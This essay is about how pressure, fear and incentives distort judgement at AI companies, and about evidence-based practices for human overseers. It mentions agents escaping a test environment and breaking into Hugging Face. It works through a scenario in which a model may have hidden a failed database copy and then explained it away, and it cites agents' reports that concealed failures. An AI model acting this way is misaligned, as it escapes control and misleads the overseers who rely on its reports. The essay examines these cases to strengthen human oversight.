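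Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes AI insiders as having both the clearest view of the technology's progress and the strongest incentives to continue. Outsiders can allow for these incentives by asking how often an insider would say the same thing if it were false. Suppose an executive would call 95% of safe models safe, but also 80% of dangerous ones. An outsider then learns very little when the executive calls a model safe. A warning deserves more attention, because the executive would be four times as likely to give one about a dangerous model as about a safe one.

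By this reasoning, people should take seriously the 2026 warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But the New York politician Alex Bores said that technology companies often say one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against proposals for mandatory outside audits. A warning is stronger evidence when the company gives up a launch because of it.

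Past decisions can also give people a stake in what they chose. *Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students divided $20 million between two parts of an imaginary company. Those who had earlier backed one part and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million. Students who had inherited the earlier choice or seen it succeed gave the previously chosen part between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw and Hoang (1995) found that professional basketball teams similarly gave more playing time to players they had chosen early in the draft, even after allowing for how well they played. Camerer and Weber (1999) found a weaker version of the effect.

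Persisting can be the right decision. If a company has spent $900 million of the $1 billion needed to train a model, that money is gone whatever it decides, and finishing costs only another $100 million. It may therefore make sense to finish a model that was not worth starting. An observer who sees the company continue can't tell whether its leaders have made this calculation or can't bear to waste the $900 million. The danger is that they treat the money spent as a reason to believe the model is safe. A testing team that approved the last three models has a similar problem, because finding a serious danger in the fourth may mean it missed the same danger before.

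### Does fear of catastrophe cloud judgement?

People who think AI could kill everyone have argued for years about how this belief affects their reasoning. Much of the debate has taken place on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Participants draw mainly on personal experience.

Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she argues that calling something an emergency does not by itself justify giving up sleep, friends and hobbies. Whether such sacrifices make sense depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what would end it. Skipping a night's sleep can help with a problem that someone must solve in five hours, but not with one that will take a year. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows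 they need money, and might sensibly work long hours at a dull job. People who don't know what would help should, she says, protect their general abilities, because they can't tell which ones they will need.

Salamon thought AI safety was mostly in this last position, and that many people were burning themselves out on work that might not help. Her argument would hold even if the danger were close, since it depends less on how much time is left than on people not knowing what would work. By the same two tests, an overseer who finds an agent loose on a company's network should probably stay up all night, because the problem is short-lived and the overseer knows what to do.

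*Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (Salamon, 2020) draws on conversations with a few hundred people who were starting to take the most dramatic predictions about AI seriously. Some began to wonder whether honesty still mattered when so much was at stake. Others thought they should let someone at an AI safety organisation make their career decisions. Salamon suggests that habits such as distrusting strange claims and keeping several goals at once protect people from nonsense, but also make it harder to think about AI risk. People who set these habits aside to think about AI risk may become worse at spotting false claims.

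Salamon uses the term *reality-masking puzzle* for a task that people get better at by hiding evidence from themselves. As a maths tutor, she noticed that she had been unconsciously prompting students to act as if they understood her. A tester could similarly learn, without ever deciding to conceal anything, to write reports that managers accept without questions, and come to think of these as good reports. Her conversations are weak evidence about how often any of this happens, because many were with people who had come to her organisation for help with their thinking.

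Later in 2022, someone else who had worked on the centre's workshops took a more radical position. They allowed that AI may be truly dangerous, but argued that much of the terror about it is really an older, private pain, and that people think frantically about the end of the world to avoid feeling this pain, much as others drink. In their view, a pounding heart shows that a person has misjudged the situation, unless that person's survival depends on what they do in the next few minutes. They concluded that people should deal with the pain first, because work done in this frantic state tends to make things worse.

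Many readers recognised themselves in this, but others replied that they were afraid for good reason. One imagined being locked in a room without water, behind a door with a five-digit code. Trying every code at one per second would take almost 28 hours. No single minute matters much, but anyone who doesn't hurry may die of thirst. Another reader answered that a racing heart wouldn't help with typing the codes. Both seem right, since panicking can be a mistake even when a problem is urgent.

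The origin of a belief doesn't refute it either. Someone may fear AI because of an anxious childhood and still be right about AI, so we have to examine the evidence to find out. In a comment on her 2022 post, Salamon says she suspects that claims of emergency spread partly because frightened people pass them on before thinking them through, but that this can't show any particular claim is false. The origin does matter when a person's fear is the only evidence. If a tester would feel alarmed by almost any new model, their alarm is weak evidence about this one, as is the reassurance of an executive who calls nearly every model safe.

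Rob Bensinger, replying to Salamon, liked her post but thought that such advice often links being calm about extinction with pleasant words such as "healthy" and "grounded" without arguing for the connection. Some people, he said, need to hear that they could do more. Salamon's own experience is a reason for caution about telling people that. She had postponed an important personal goal because she expected powerful AI soon. She checked her decision carefully, and friends thought she was coping, but she later found it hard to care about anything.

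In 2026 another contributor to the site distinguished three problems: stress, defeatism and carrying on as if nothing unusual were happening. Before a release decision, a stressed tester might miss a result, a defeatist one might see it but think reporting it pointless, and one carrying on as usual might file it as routine. Telling everyone to calm down could help the first tester but make the third one worse. The contributor had no systematic data, but said that colleagues had become more productive when someone addressed these problems.

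The same contributor worried most about desperate acts. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people then began saying the "endgame" had arrived. The contributor thought that desperation sometimes leads to good results but that frightened people could also do serious harm. The contributor admitted having no good solution.

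Suppose 20 people could each publish details of a dangerous software flaw to force a company to act, and that publishing would be harmful. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. A person tempted to act alone should therefore ask why others with the same information have not.

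### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Fear of a catastrophe can also persuade people to build the thing they fear. A company may argue that it should develop powerful AI because otherwise someone less careful will. This argument has four premises:

- Someone else will build it anyway. This is true if others have the money, computers and knowledge they need, and nothing is likely to stop them. It isn't enough that someone will build it eventually, because a delay could give researchers time to make it safer.
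- The other builder would be less careful. Good intentions do not make this true. The careful company must be willing to do something its rival would not, such as cancel a profitable launch.
- Taking part gives the careful company enough influence. It could get this by reaching the most dangerous systems first, or by developing safety methods that its rivals adopt.
- Its participation does not make the race much worse, for instance by attracting investors or leading rivals to cut their testing.

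A simple model shows how these fit together. Let r be the chance of a catastrophe if a rival gets there first, and c the chance if the careful company does. If the company joins the race, it has a chance q of coming first, and its presence adds d to the danger. If it stays out, there is a chance b that someone else builds the technology. Then

risk if it joins = q × c + (1 − q) × r + d

risk if it stays out = b × r

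In the table, r is always 20%. The first row uses c = 10%, q = 50%, d = 2 percentage points and b = 100%, and each later row changes one of these. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption | Risk if it joins | Risk if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 17% | 20% |
| Others might not build it (b = 80%) | 17% | 16% |
| The company is only a little safer (c = 17%) | 20.5% | 20% |
| The company probably won't be first (q = 10%) | 21% | 20% |
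| Joining speeds up the race more (d = 6 points) | 21% | 20% |

The argument works only in the first row. The model leaves out the benefits of AI and any safety methods that rivals might copy, both of which could favour joining. But it shows that joining can be wrong even when others are racing.

Nobody can measure these numbers well, so motivated reasoning can influence people's estimates. People inside a company know their colleagues' good intentions but mostly see their rivals' products and mistakes, so each company can easily believe it is the most careful, though at most one can be right. Jacob Coxon said on resigning that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger agreed about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. Both statements could be true, because a company can try its best and still add more danger than it removes.

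Whether the first premise is true also depends partly on how many people believe it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States can't pause because China won't. If Chinese officials say the same about the United States, each side gives the other its reason to continue. The premise may then be true for each country acting alone, even though the two could pause if they acted together.

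Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would do best by racing even if it knew that everyone else would slow down. But the more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed a 2026 petition for an international framework to pace development seem to prefer slowing down if others do too. They think a single company can't do it alone under intense competition. In that case the main obstacle is a lack of assurance about what rivals will do, which an agreement could provide. Outsiders can also use the petition to test a company's claim that it races only because it must, since such a company should welcome a rule that binds everyone.

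### The Manhattan Project

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed the petition, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Many of the project's scientists joined because of a similar argument. Chemists in Berlin had discovered that uranium atoms could be split, and refugees from Hitler feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, then working in England, persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one.

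Rotblat moved to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in early 1944, and explained in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) why he left within a year. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked but stayed; according to *Joseph Rotblat*, he still thought the Germans might find a shortcut. Late that year, American investigators in Strasbourg found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that this made him decide to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

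Some details of Rotblat's account are doubtful. The historian Barton Bernstein questioned his memory of the dinner, and Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown suggested that Groves might have been testing his loyalty. But Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge, so the remark is plausible.

Rotblat also reported why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to argue about its future afterwards. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use the results. This is one man's impression, partly from conversations long afterwards, and he might have judged the people who stayed harshly. But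 he also said he couldn't promise to act differently in a similar situation.

Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's research division, did ask why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. In an interview recorded in 1982 and published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he said he called a meeting about the question in early 1945, and about twenty people came. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had warned him against holding it, but attended and dominated the discussion. The group concluded that they should finish and demonstrate the bomb so that the countries founding the United Nations would know it existed. They feared that the military might otherwise keep it secret. Wilson called this conclusion a "rationalization".

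The founding countries signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first bomb test. The group's new reason had now partly lapsed as well, but the work went on. Wilson later said he could not understand why he had not walked away. *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (Word and Silence, 2019), a collection of quotations about the project, quotes him comparing himself and his colleagues to automatons and saying he knew of nobody who had left. But Rotblat, who had worked in Wilson's own group, had left. Security officers had forbidden Rotblat to explain why, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Secrecy may have kept Wilson from learning that a colleague shared his doubts and had acted on them.

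Richard Feynman, another physicist at Los Alamos, told the BBC in 1981 that he had joined because of the German threat and never reconsidered when Germany was defeated. He thought this was immoral. His account describes something simpler than motivated reasoning, because he had stopped asking whether he needed a new justification and so did not look for one.

There are less damning explanations. Most of the scientists did not have Rotblat's information, and Wilson recalled that they learned only at the end of the war how little Germany had achieved. The United States was also still fighting Japan, with terrible loss of life, so the bomb had a military purpose even without Germany. The people most likely to object may never have come to Los Alamos. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, refused to work on the bomb.

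Historians also put more weight on the organisation than on individual consciences. In Bernstein's account, American leaders assumed from early on that they would use the bomb once they had it, and nobody with influence over the decision reopened the question. In 1943, officials were already discussing the Japanese fleet as a possible first target. The chemist Glenn Seaborg told the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, for *Always the Target*, that scientists still believed in 1944 that the target would be Germany. If so, many of them were working for a purpose that the people in charge did not share. Even a mass resignation at Los Alamos might have come too late to prevent a bomb.

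At the project's Chicago laboratory, by contrast, a committee led by James Franck and including Seaborg urged the government in June 1945 to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. Chicago had finished most of its part of the work by then, while Los Alamos was rushing towards the first test. The Chicago scientists may have acted differently because they had more time to think, though the two laboratories also had different leaders and staff.

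AI companies have better evidence for the first premise of the race argument than Rotblat's colleagues had by the end of 1944, because they can see their rivals' models on sale. Their other premises are harder to check. Rotblat's reason for building the bomb was specific enough that an intelligence report could disprove it. Wilson later said in *Week of the Bomb Tuesday* that he could continue because the bomb was supposed to end war as people knew it, a claim nobody could have disproved in 1945.

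## Which practices protect a decision made under pressure?

Several practices can protect a decision when the people making it are tired, hurried or attached to an answer. One is for people joining a project to write down what would make them leave it. If Richard Feynman had done this on his first day at Los Alamos, the note might have prompted him to reconsider when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Researchers have tried most of these practices on doctors, pilots or students, and only a few on people checking an AI system's work.

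### Answering before the system does

The overseer reads the case, writes down an answer and how confident they are in it, and only then looks at the system's answer. If they change their mind, they write down why. This should keep the system's answer from becoming the starting point for their thinking.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar methods on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, helped by a simulated AI that was correct for 75% of the meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer alone, wait 30 seconds, or press a button before they saw the suggestion. Researchers call such obstacles *cognitive forcing*.

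| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles helped people resist bad suggestions, but they still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI at all. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the obstacles made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (roughly 67% instead of 72%). If the same shifts occurred with a system that is right 95% of the time, then in 1,000 cases people would answer about 10 more correctly when the system was wrong and about 48 fewer correctly when it was right. That is worth it only if accepting a wrong answer is at least about five times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it often is in safety testing.

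The three obstacles worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait. Participants found the versions with obstacles more complex. They liked these versions only slightly less on average, and that difference could be chance. However, the people who liked and trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong. A company that lets its reviewers choose their favourite review tool could end up with the one that catches the fewest errors.

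Experts show a weaker version of the same pattern. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs with an AI's help. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its answer immediately. When the AI was right, those who answered first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Answering first took no extra time on average.

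Answering before the AI had another drawback. Radiologists who had committed to an answer changed it in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed. When they saw a problem that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's view 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the other group. Answering first seems to make people stick to their own view, so it works better with a rule that any serious disagreement goes to someone else.

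*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 doctors, which found no clear overall difference between answering before consulting a GPT-4 system and consulting it first. Doctors scored 82% when they answered first and 85% when they consulted the system first, compared with 75% without AI. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, those who answered first did about 9 points worse. They pasted their answers into the system, which was supposed to analyse the case independently but seemed to be swayed by what they had written. An overseer who wants a second view from a model should therefore ask for it in a new conversation that doesn't include their own view.

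Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations. But when Swaroop and colleagues put people under a countdown, answering before seeing the AI's answer did limit the rise in overreliance.

A team can also have a person and an AI answer independently, with a second person breaking any tie. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this procedure on 10 existing datasets in *Beyond AI advice*. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice. The tie-breakers sided against a wrong AI only 47% of the time, so a tester who had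 correctly objected would lose the vote more often than not. An overseer's job is to catch these cases, so a disagreement should lead to more investigation rather than a vote.

### Deciding in advance what would stop a release

A *stopping condition* is a written rule for halting a project or postponing a release if a particular finding appears. The team specifies what observation would trigger the rule, what would happen next, who would decide, and what evidence would lift the halt. It does this before it has any results, when nobody yet knows which answer will be convenient. The rule also settles who has the burden of proof. If the Challenger engineers and managers had agreed the summer before the launch that no shuttle would fly with its joints below 12°C, the engineers would not have had to prove on the evening before the launch that the cold was dangerous.

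Deciding in advance how to respond may protect a decision made under pressure, but the evidence is indirect. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared ways of stopping people from putting more money into a failing product. One of the most effective was to set a minimum target in advance and agree to change course if the product missed it. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of "if X happens, I will do Y" plans and found that people who made them did considerably better at reaching their goals, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Most of those goals were personal, such as exercising more, and nobody was pressing the participants to abandon them.

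Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that AI agents should record, for every important decision, what would have made it go the other way. The suggested record has five parts: the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the confidence, and what would prove the recommendation wrong. Lumbroso worries that an agent can shape an explanation to win approval instead of to inform. "I kept the newer version" could do either, but adding "because the older one used a service that no longer exists" gives a reviewer something to check. The paper offers a few examples from Lumbroso's own projects and no controlled test.

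A badly written condition for postponing a release can be worse than none. Suppose a team agrees to postpone if any log looks as though the model hid something, and 0.5% of harmless logs look like this. Among 1,000 harmless logs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The rule would stop nearly every release, and people would soon learn to ignore it. The team would do better to specify which check a suspicious log must pass, and to postpone the release only if a suspicious log hasn't passed it.

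### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, a team about to carry out a plan imagines that the plan has already failed badly. Each person silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, and then they take turns reading one out until the list is complete. The leader uses the list to improve the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article. Since everyone has to explain the failure, nobody seems disloyal for pointing out a problem, and writing alone first keeps people from agreeing with whoever speaks first.

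According to *The premortem*, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened listed about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good, and a longer list is useful only if it contains something the team would otherwise have missed. Klein's article cited the study in support of the method but overstated the result, saying that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

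*The premortem* describes an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of experts rated the risks each team found, and teams that did a premortem found more that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the unlikely problems that had occurred in the real project.

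Other studies have mostly measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a flu outbreak, and a premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found a drop in confidence among 53 students. But these results don't show that confidence became more accurate, because a premortem could lower people's confidence in a good plan too.

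*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results or their own performance. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A testing team could, for example, decide that a release would fail because of hackers or the press. The leader can counter this by asking what the team could do about each reason before the release. A premortem takes perhaps an hour and works best while there is still time to change the plan.

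### Checklists for emergencies

A crisis checklist sets out the steps that people must not forget in a particular emergency. With a *read–do* checklist, someone reads each step aloud and the team carries it out. With a *do–confirm* checklist, people work from memory, then stop to check that they have missed nothing. Both kinds reduce the demand on working memory, the ability that stress most reliably impairs.

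Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested checklists with 17 operating-theatre teams in 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for half of its emergencies, chosen at random. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with a checklist and 23% without one, and every team did better with checklists. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* reports similar results from two other simulations. In one, the share of critical steps that people missed fell from 33% to 10%.

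Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021) got a much less encouraging result in *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*. They ran 100 simulated emergencies at 22 Swedish primary care centres, using the centres' own rooms and equipment. For 45 of the emergencies, they put checklists on the wall and the emergency trolley, after briefly introducing them at the end of a lecture. The checklists sped up only one of ten treatments, giving sugar to an unconscious patient with low blood glucose, and didn't make teams more likely to carry out all the steps.

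A list of steps can't fix many of the problems the teams had. They used an adrenaline injector wrongly 28 times out of 37, for example by holding it upside down. An AI tester who reads "check the server's own record" will likewise be unable to do it if they have never opened that record and don't have the password. Yet 90% of the Swedish participants said they would use the checklists in a real emergency. People can like a checklist that does almost nothing for them, so whether they like a safeguard doesn't show whether it helps.

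### Rehearsal, speaking up and a racing heart

*Stress inoculation training* prepares people before the pressure starts. They learn how stress affects them, practise ways of coping, and then use these under increasingly realistic pressure. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants and found that the training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. The correlation between training and performance was about 0.30, equivalent to roughly 0.6 standard deviations. However, many of the trainees were students with problems such as exam anxiety. The training also had several parts, so the result doesn't show how much the realistic rehearsal contributed.

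The Swedish simulations offer weak evidence that rehearsal helps. Teams took a median of 186 seconds to give oxygen in the first emergency and 96 seconds in the second, after they had received feedback and practised with their own equipment. The two emergencies were different, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. An AI company could rehearse by planting logs with known answers and asking testers to deal with them late in the evening under a time limit. This would take hours of staff time, but it would also reveal missing passwords and wrong phone numbers before a real emergency.

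Crew resource management teaches flight crews to share information and challenge one another. Airlines adopted it after several accidents. In December 1978, for example, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned that fuel was getting low but did not insist, and the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Crews now learn to raise a concern by addressing the person by name, stating the concern, describing the problem, proposing an action and asking for agreement. Captains learn to invite such challenges.

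O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations of crew resource management training and found large improvements in attitudes and behaviour and a medium-sized one in knowledge. It is much harder to establish whether the training prevents accidents, because airliners so rarely crash. The training also takes days and needs regular refreshers, and speaking up helps only if senior crew members listen.

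*Arousal reappraisal* takes much less effort. A person who notices their heart racing tells themselves that their body is getting ready to perform, to try to see the situation as a challenge instead of a threat. Jamieson and colleagues (2010) told some of 60 students preparing for a graduate entrance exam that arousal could help them, and these students scored higher in mathematics than the others. Bosshard and Gomez (2024) combined many later trials and found an average improvement of only about 0.2 standard deviations on tasks such as exams and speeches. Reappraisal may steady a tester who has to phone an executive, but there is no good reason to expect it to help them notice a misleading log.

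### Assigned and sincere dissent

Some teams appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against the group's preferred choice. This is easy to arrange and protects the person who objects, since everyone knows that objecting is their job. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups were better at generating solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. In related experiments, Nemeth's team found that hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People can dismiss a devil's advocate as playing a part, and may feel they have considered the other side.

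In an experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002), assigning group members to play devil's advocate reduced groups' tendency to look for supporting evidence, though sincere dissent reduced it more. Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that argued against another AI's recommendation, and found that it showed some promise in helping groups rely on that AI appropriately.

A leader can't order colleagues to disagree sincerely, but can find out who already does by collecting written judgements before a discussion. If four testers write that a model is ready and the fifth writes that it isn't, the fifth should speak first. This takes a few minutes and causes some discomfort, and the dissenter may become unpopular.

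### Which practices have the best evidence?

The ranking below reflects how strong the evidence is that each practice improves decisions or performance in any setting. The order is debatable, especially in the middle.

| | Practice | Evidence | Tested with AI systems? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crisis checklists | Large gains in realistic simulations with professionals, but almost none in the Swedish trial | No | Preparation and training |
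| 2 | Rehearsal under stress | Moderate gains across 37 studies, many with anxious students | No | Hours of staff time |
| 3 | Answering before the system | Many experiments; people follow less wrong advice but are no more accurate overall | Yes, repeatedly | More right advice rejected |
| 4 | Crew resource management | Better attitudes and behaviour; effect on accidents unclear | No | Days of training |
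| 5 | Sincere dissent | Consistently beats assigned dissent in a few experiments | Only an AI devil's advocate | Friction in the team |
| 6 | Premortem | One good experiment on finding risks; others mostly measured confidence | No | About an hour |
| 7 | Arousal reappraisal | Many trials, small average gain, little relevance to spotting errors | No | About a minute |
| 8 | Stopping conditions | Indirect evidence only | No | Less flexibility |

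"No" means that there seem to be no published trials with people who oversee AI systems. For these people, answering first should arguably rank first, because it is the only practice that researchers have repeatedly tested against automation bias. Stopping conditions rank last because hardly anyone has tested them directly, not because they have failed. They are the only practice here that directly addresses how a deadline can change what people have to prove.

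### The night before a release

At 11:40 at night, a tester who has been working since breakfast opens the log of a test in which a model had to copy customer records between two databases. The company plans to release the model at nine the next morning. One batch failed. The model tried again with the error messages switched off, then reported that it had copied everything. The second attempt may have worked, or the model may have hidden the error.

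The tester asks the model what happened. According to its reply, a brief network fault caused the failure, the second attempt succeeded, and the model switched off the messages because they were repetitive. The tester finds a network fault in the log at about the right time and feels reassured, although the entry supports only the first of the three claims. Everyone else is asleep, and the tester can't prove that anything is wrong. The tester marks the log as explained, and the summary for the morning meeting doesn't mention it.

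The explanation should have reassured the tester very little. Suppose the tester thought, before asking, that there was a 20% chance the model had hidden the error. If a model that had done nothing wrong would give a plausible explanation 95% of the time, and one that had hidden an error would do so 80% of the time, hearing the explanation lowers that chance only to 17%. If releasing a model that hides errors is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, the company should wait whenever the chance is above about 5%. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed their failures, so it isn't far-fetched that the model hid the error.

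The same night could go differently if the team had prepared for it:

| When | What happens | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| A month earlier | The team rehearses a late-night alarm, and testers learn to open the database's own record, which the model can't edit | Stress narrowing the search to whatever is familiar |
| Three weeks earlier | In a premortem, someone imagines that a tester saw a warning and explained it away | Overconfidence in the testing plan |
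| The same day | The team writes a stopping condition: if a log suggests that the model hid an error, the release waits until a record outside the model's control clears it | Motivated reasoning, and having to prove danger instead of safety |
| 11:40 pm | The tester feels their heart racing and takes it as a sign of readiness | Treating the situation as a threat |
| 11:42 pm | Before asking the model anything, the tester writes: "20% chance it hid the error. A complete second database would change my mind." | Automation bias, and doubting one's own sound judgement |
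| 11:45 pm | The tester follows a short checklist: save the log, count the records in the second database, ask the model for its explanation, call the second tester | Forgotten steps, and confirmation bias |
| 12:05 am | The second tester reads the log before hearing what anyone else thinks | Copying a colleague's mistake |
| 12:20 am | The tester phones the person in charge of the release, states the concern and the record count, and proposes what to do | Keeping quiet in front of a senior colleague |

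The decision now depends mainly on the database. Suppose all the records would be there 90% of the time if the model had been honest, and 10% of the time if it had hidden an error. If the records are complete, the chance that it hid an error falls to about 2%, and the release can go ahead at nine. If some are missing, the chance rises to about 65%, and the release waits. The tester has spent 40 minutes and woken two people, which is reasonable for one worrying log but would be absurd for every log.

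The two testers could still disagree after seeing the count. If they do, the log isn't cleared, because the condition they wrote three weeks earlier requires both of them to consider it cleared.

### How the practices fail

People can fill in a checklist without doing what it says. Records at one children's hospital showed that staff completed the surgical checklist every time, but when Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations there, they found that teams often left steps out. This may help explain why results from surgical checklists vary. In a study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff began using one (Haynes and colleagues, 2009). When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance (Urbach and colleagues, 2014). The Ontario hospitals also started with a lower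 death rate, so they had fewer deaths to prevent.

A checklist is harder to fill in by rote if it asks for findings. A tired tester can tick "checked the database" without looking, but if the checklist asks how many records there are, the tester has to look or make up a number. Managers can also occasionally include a case with a known fault to see whether testers using the checklist catch it.

Stopping conditions tend to fail when they are needed. After seal damage on a shuttle flight in April 1985, NASA made the problem a formal launch constraint, so the shuttle could not fly until someone resolved or waived it. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that managers had waived the constraint for six flights in a row before the disaster.

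A team under pressure might reinterpret a condition for stopping a release instead of waiving it, which can be harder to notice. For example, "the model hid an error" might become "the model deliberately hid an error", which no log could prove. Reinterpretation is harder when the condition describes something that two people could observe and agree on, and when the person making the decision isn't responsible for the launch date. Teams do sometimes need to override a rule that turns out to be foolish, and Gaube and colleagues include professional judgement as well as established criteria among the reasons for an overseer to step in. A team that overrides a rule should write down why before the release, in words it would be willing to read out after an accident.

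Every extra step also takes time from other work. Suppose a tester has eight hours to read 60 suspicious logs, at eight minutes each. If writing down a judgement first adds three minutes per log, the tester can read only about 44. A tester who used to spot 60% of the real problems in the logs they read would now have to spot more than 82.5% to find more problems overall, because the other 16 logs go unread. No experiment on answering first suggests that experts improve by close to that much. It makes more sense to use the step only for the few logs that could change the release decision. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend adding friction at strategic points.

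Using more practices doesn't necessarily give more protection. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts written by an AI, some of which contained planted errors. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Those who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and those who considered changes accepted the most, but neither group differed reliably from the group that did neither exercise. Doing both was no better than examining assumptions alone. Participants nevertheless rated the exercise about changes as more helpful.

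## What can organisations change to reduce the pressure itself?

A tester with eight hours to read 60 suspicious logs can learn to use those hours better, but the tester's employer could also hire a second tester or postpone the launch. Hardly anyone has studied such changes at AI companies. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared programmes that help doctors cope with programmes that change their working conditions. The researchers mostly measured how exhausted the doctors felt, not how well they made decisions.

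### Changing the person or changing the work

*Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) combined 20 comparisons covering 1,550 doctors. Twelve tested programmes for individual doctors, such as mindfulness, exercise or communication training, and eight tested changes to the work. Five of these eight only changed shifts or cut the workload, while the other three also tried to improve teamwork and the way the organisation ran. The last column below gives the average emotional exhaustion score, on a scale from 0 to 54.

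| | Comparisons | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Exhaustion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | – | – | 17.9 |
| Changing the person | 12 | −0.18 (−0.32 to −0.03) | 16.2 |
| Changing the work | 8 | −0.45 (−0.62 to −0.28) | 13.9 |

The average doctor whose work changed was less exhausted than about 67% of the doctors in the comparison groups. For programmes aimed at individual doctors, the figure was about 57%. The difference between the two approaches was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but nobody had randomly assigned hospitals to them, so the hospitals that changed the work may have differed in other ways. Doctors also rated their own exhaustion, knowing whether their hours had fallen. None of the studies specifically recruited severely burned-out doctors, so the results may not apply to someone who is already ill.

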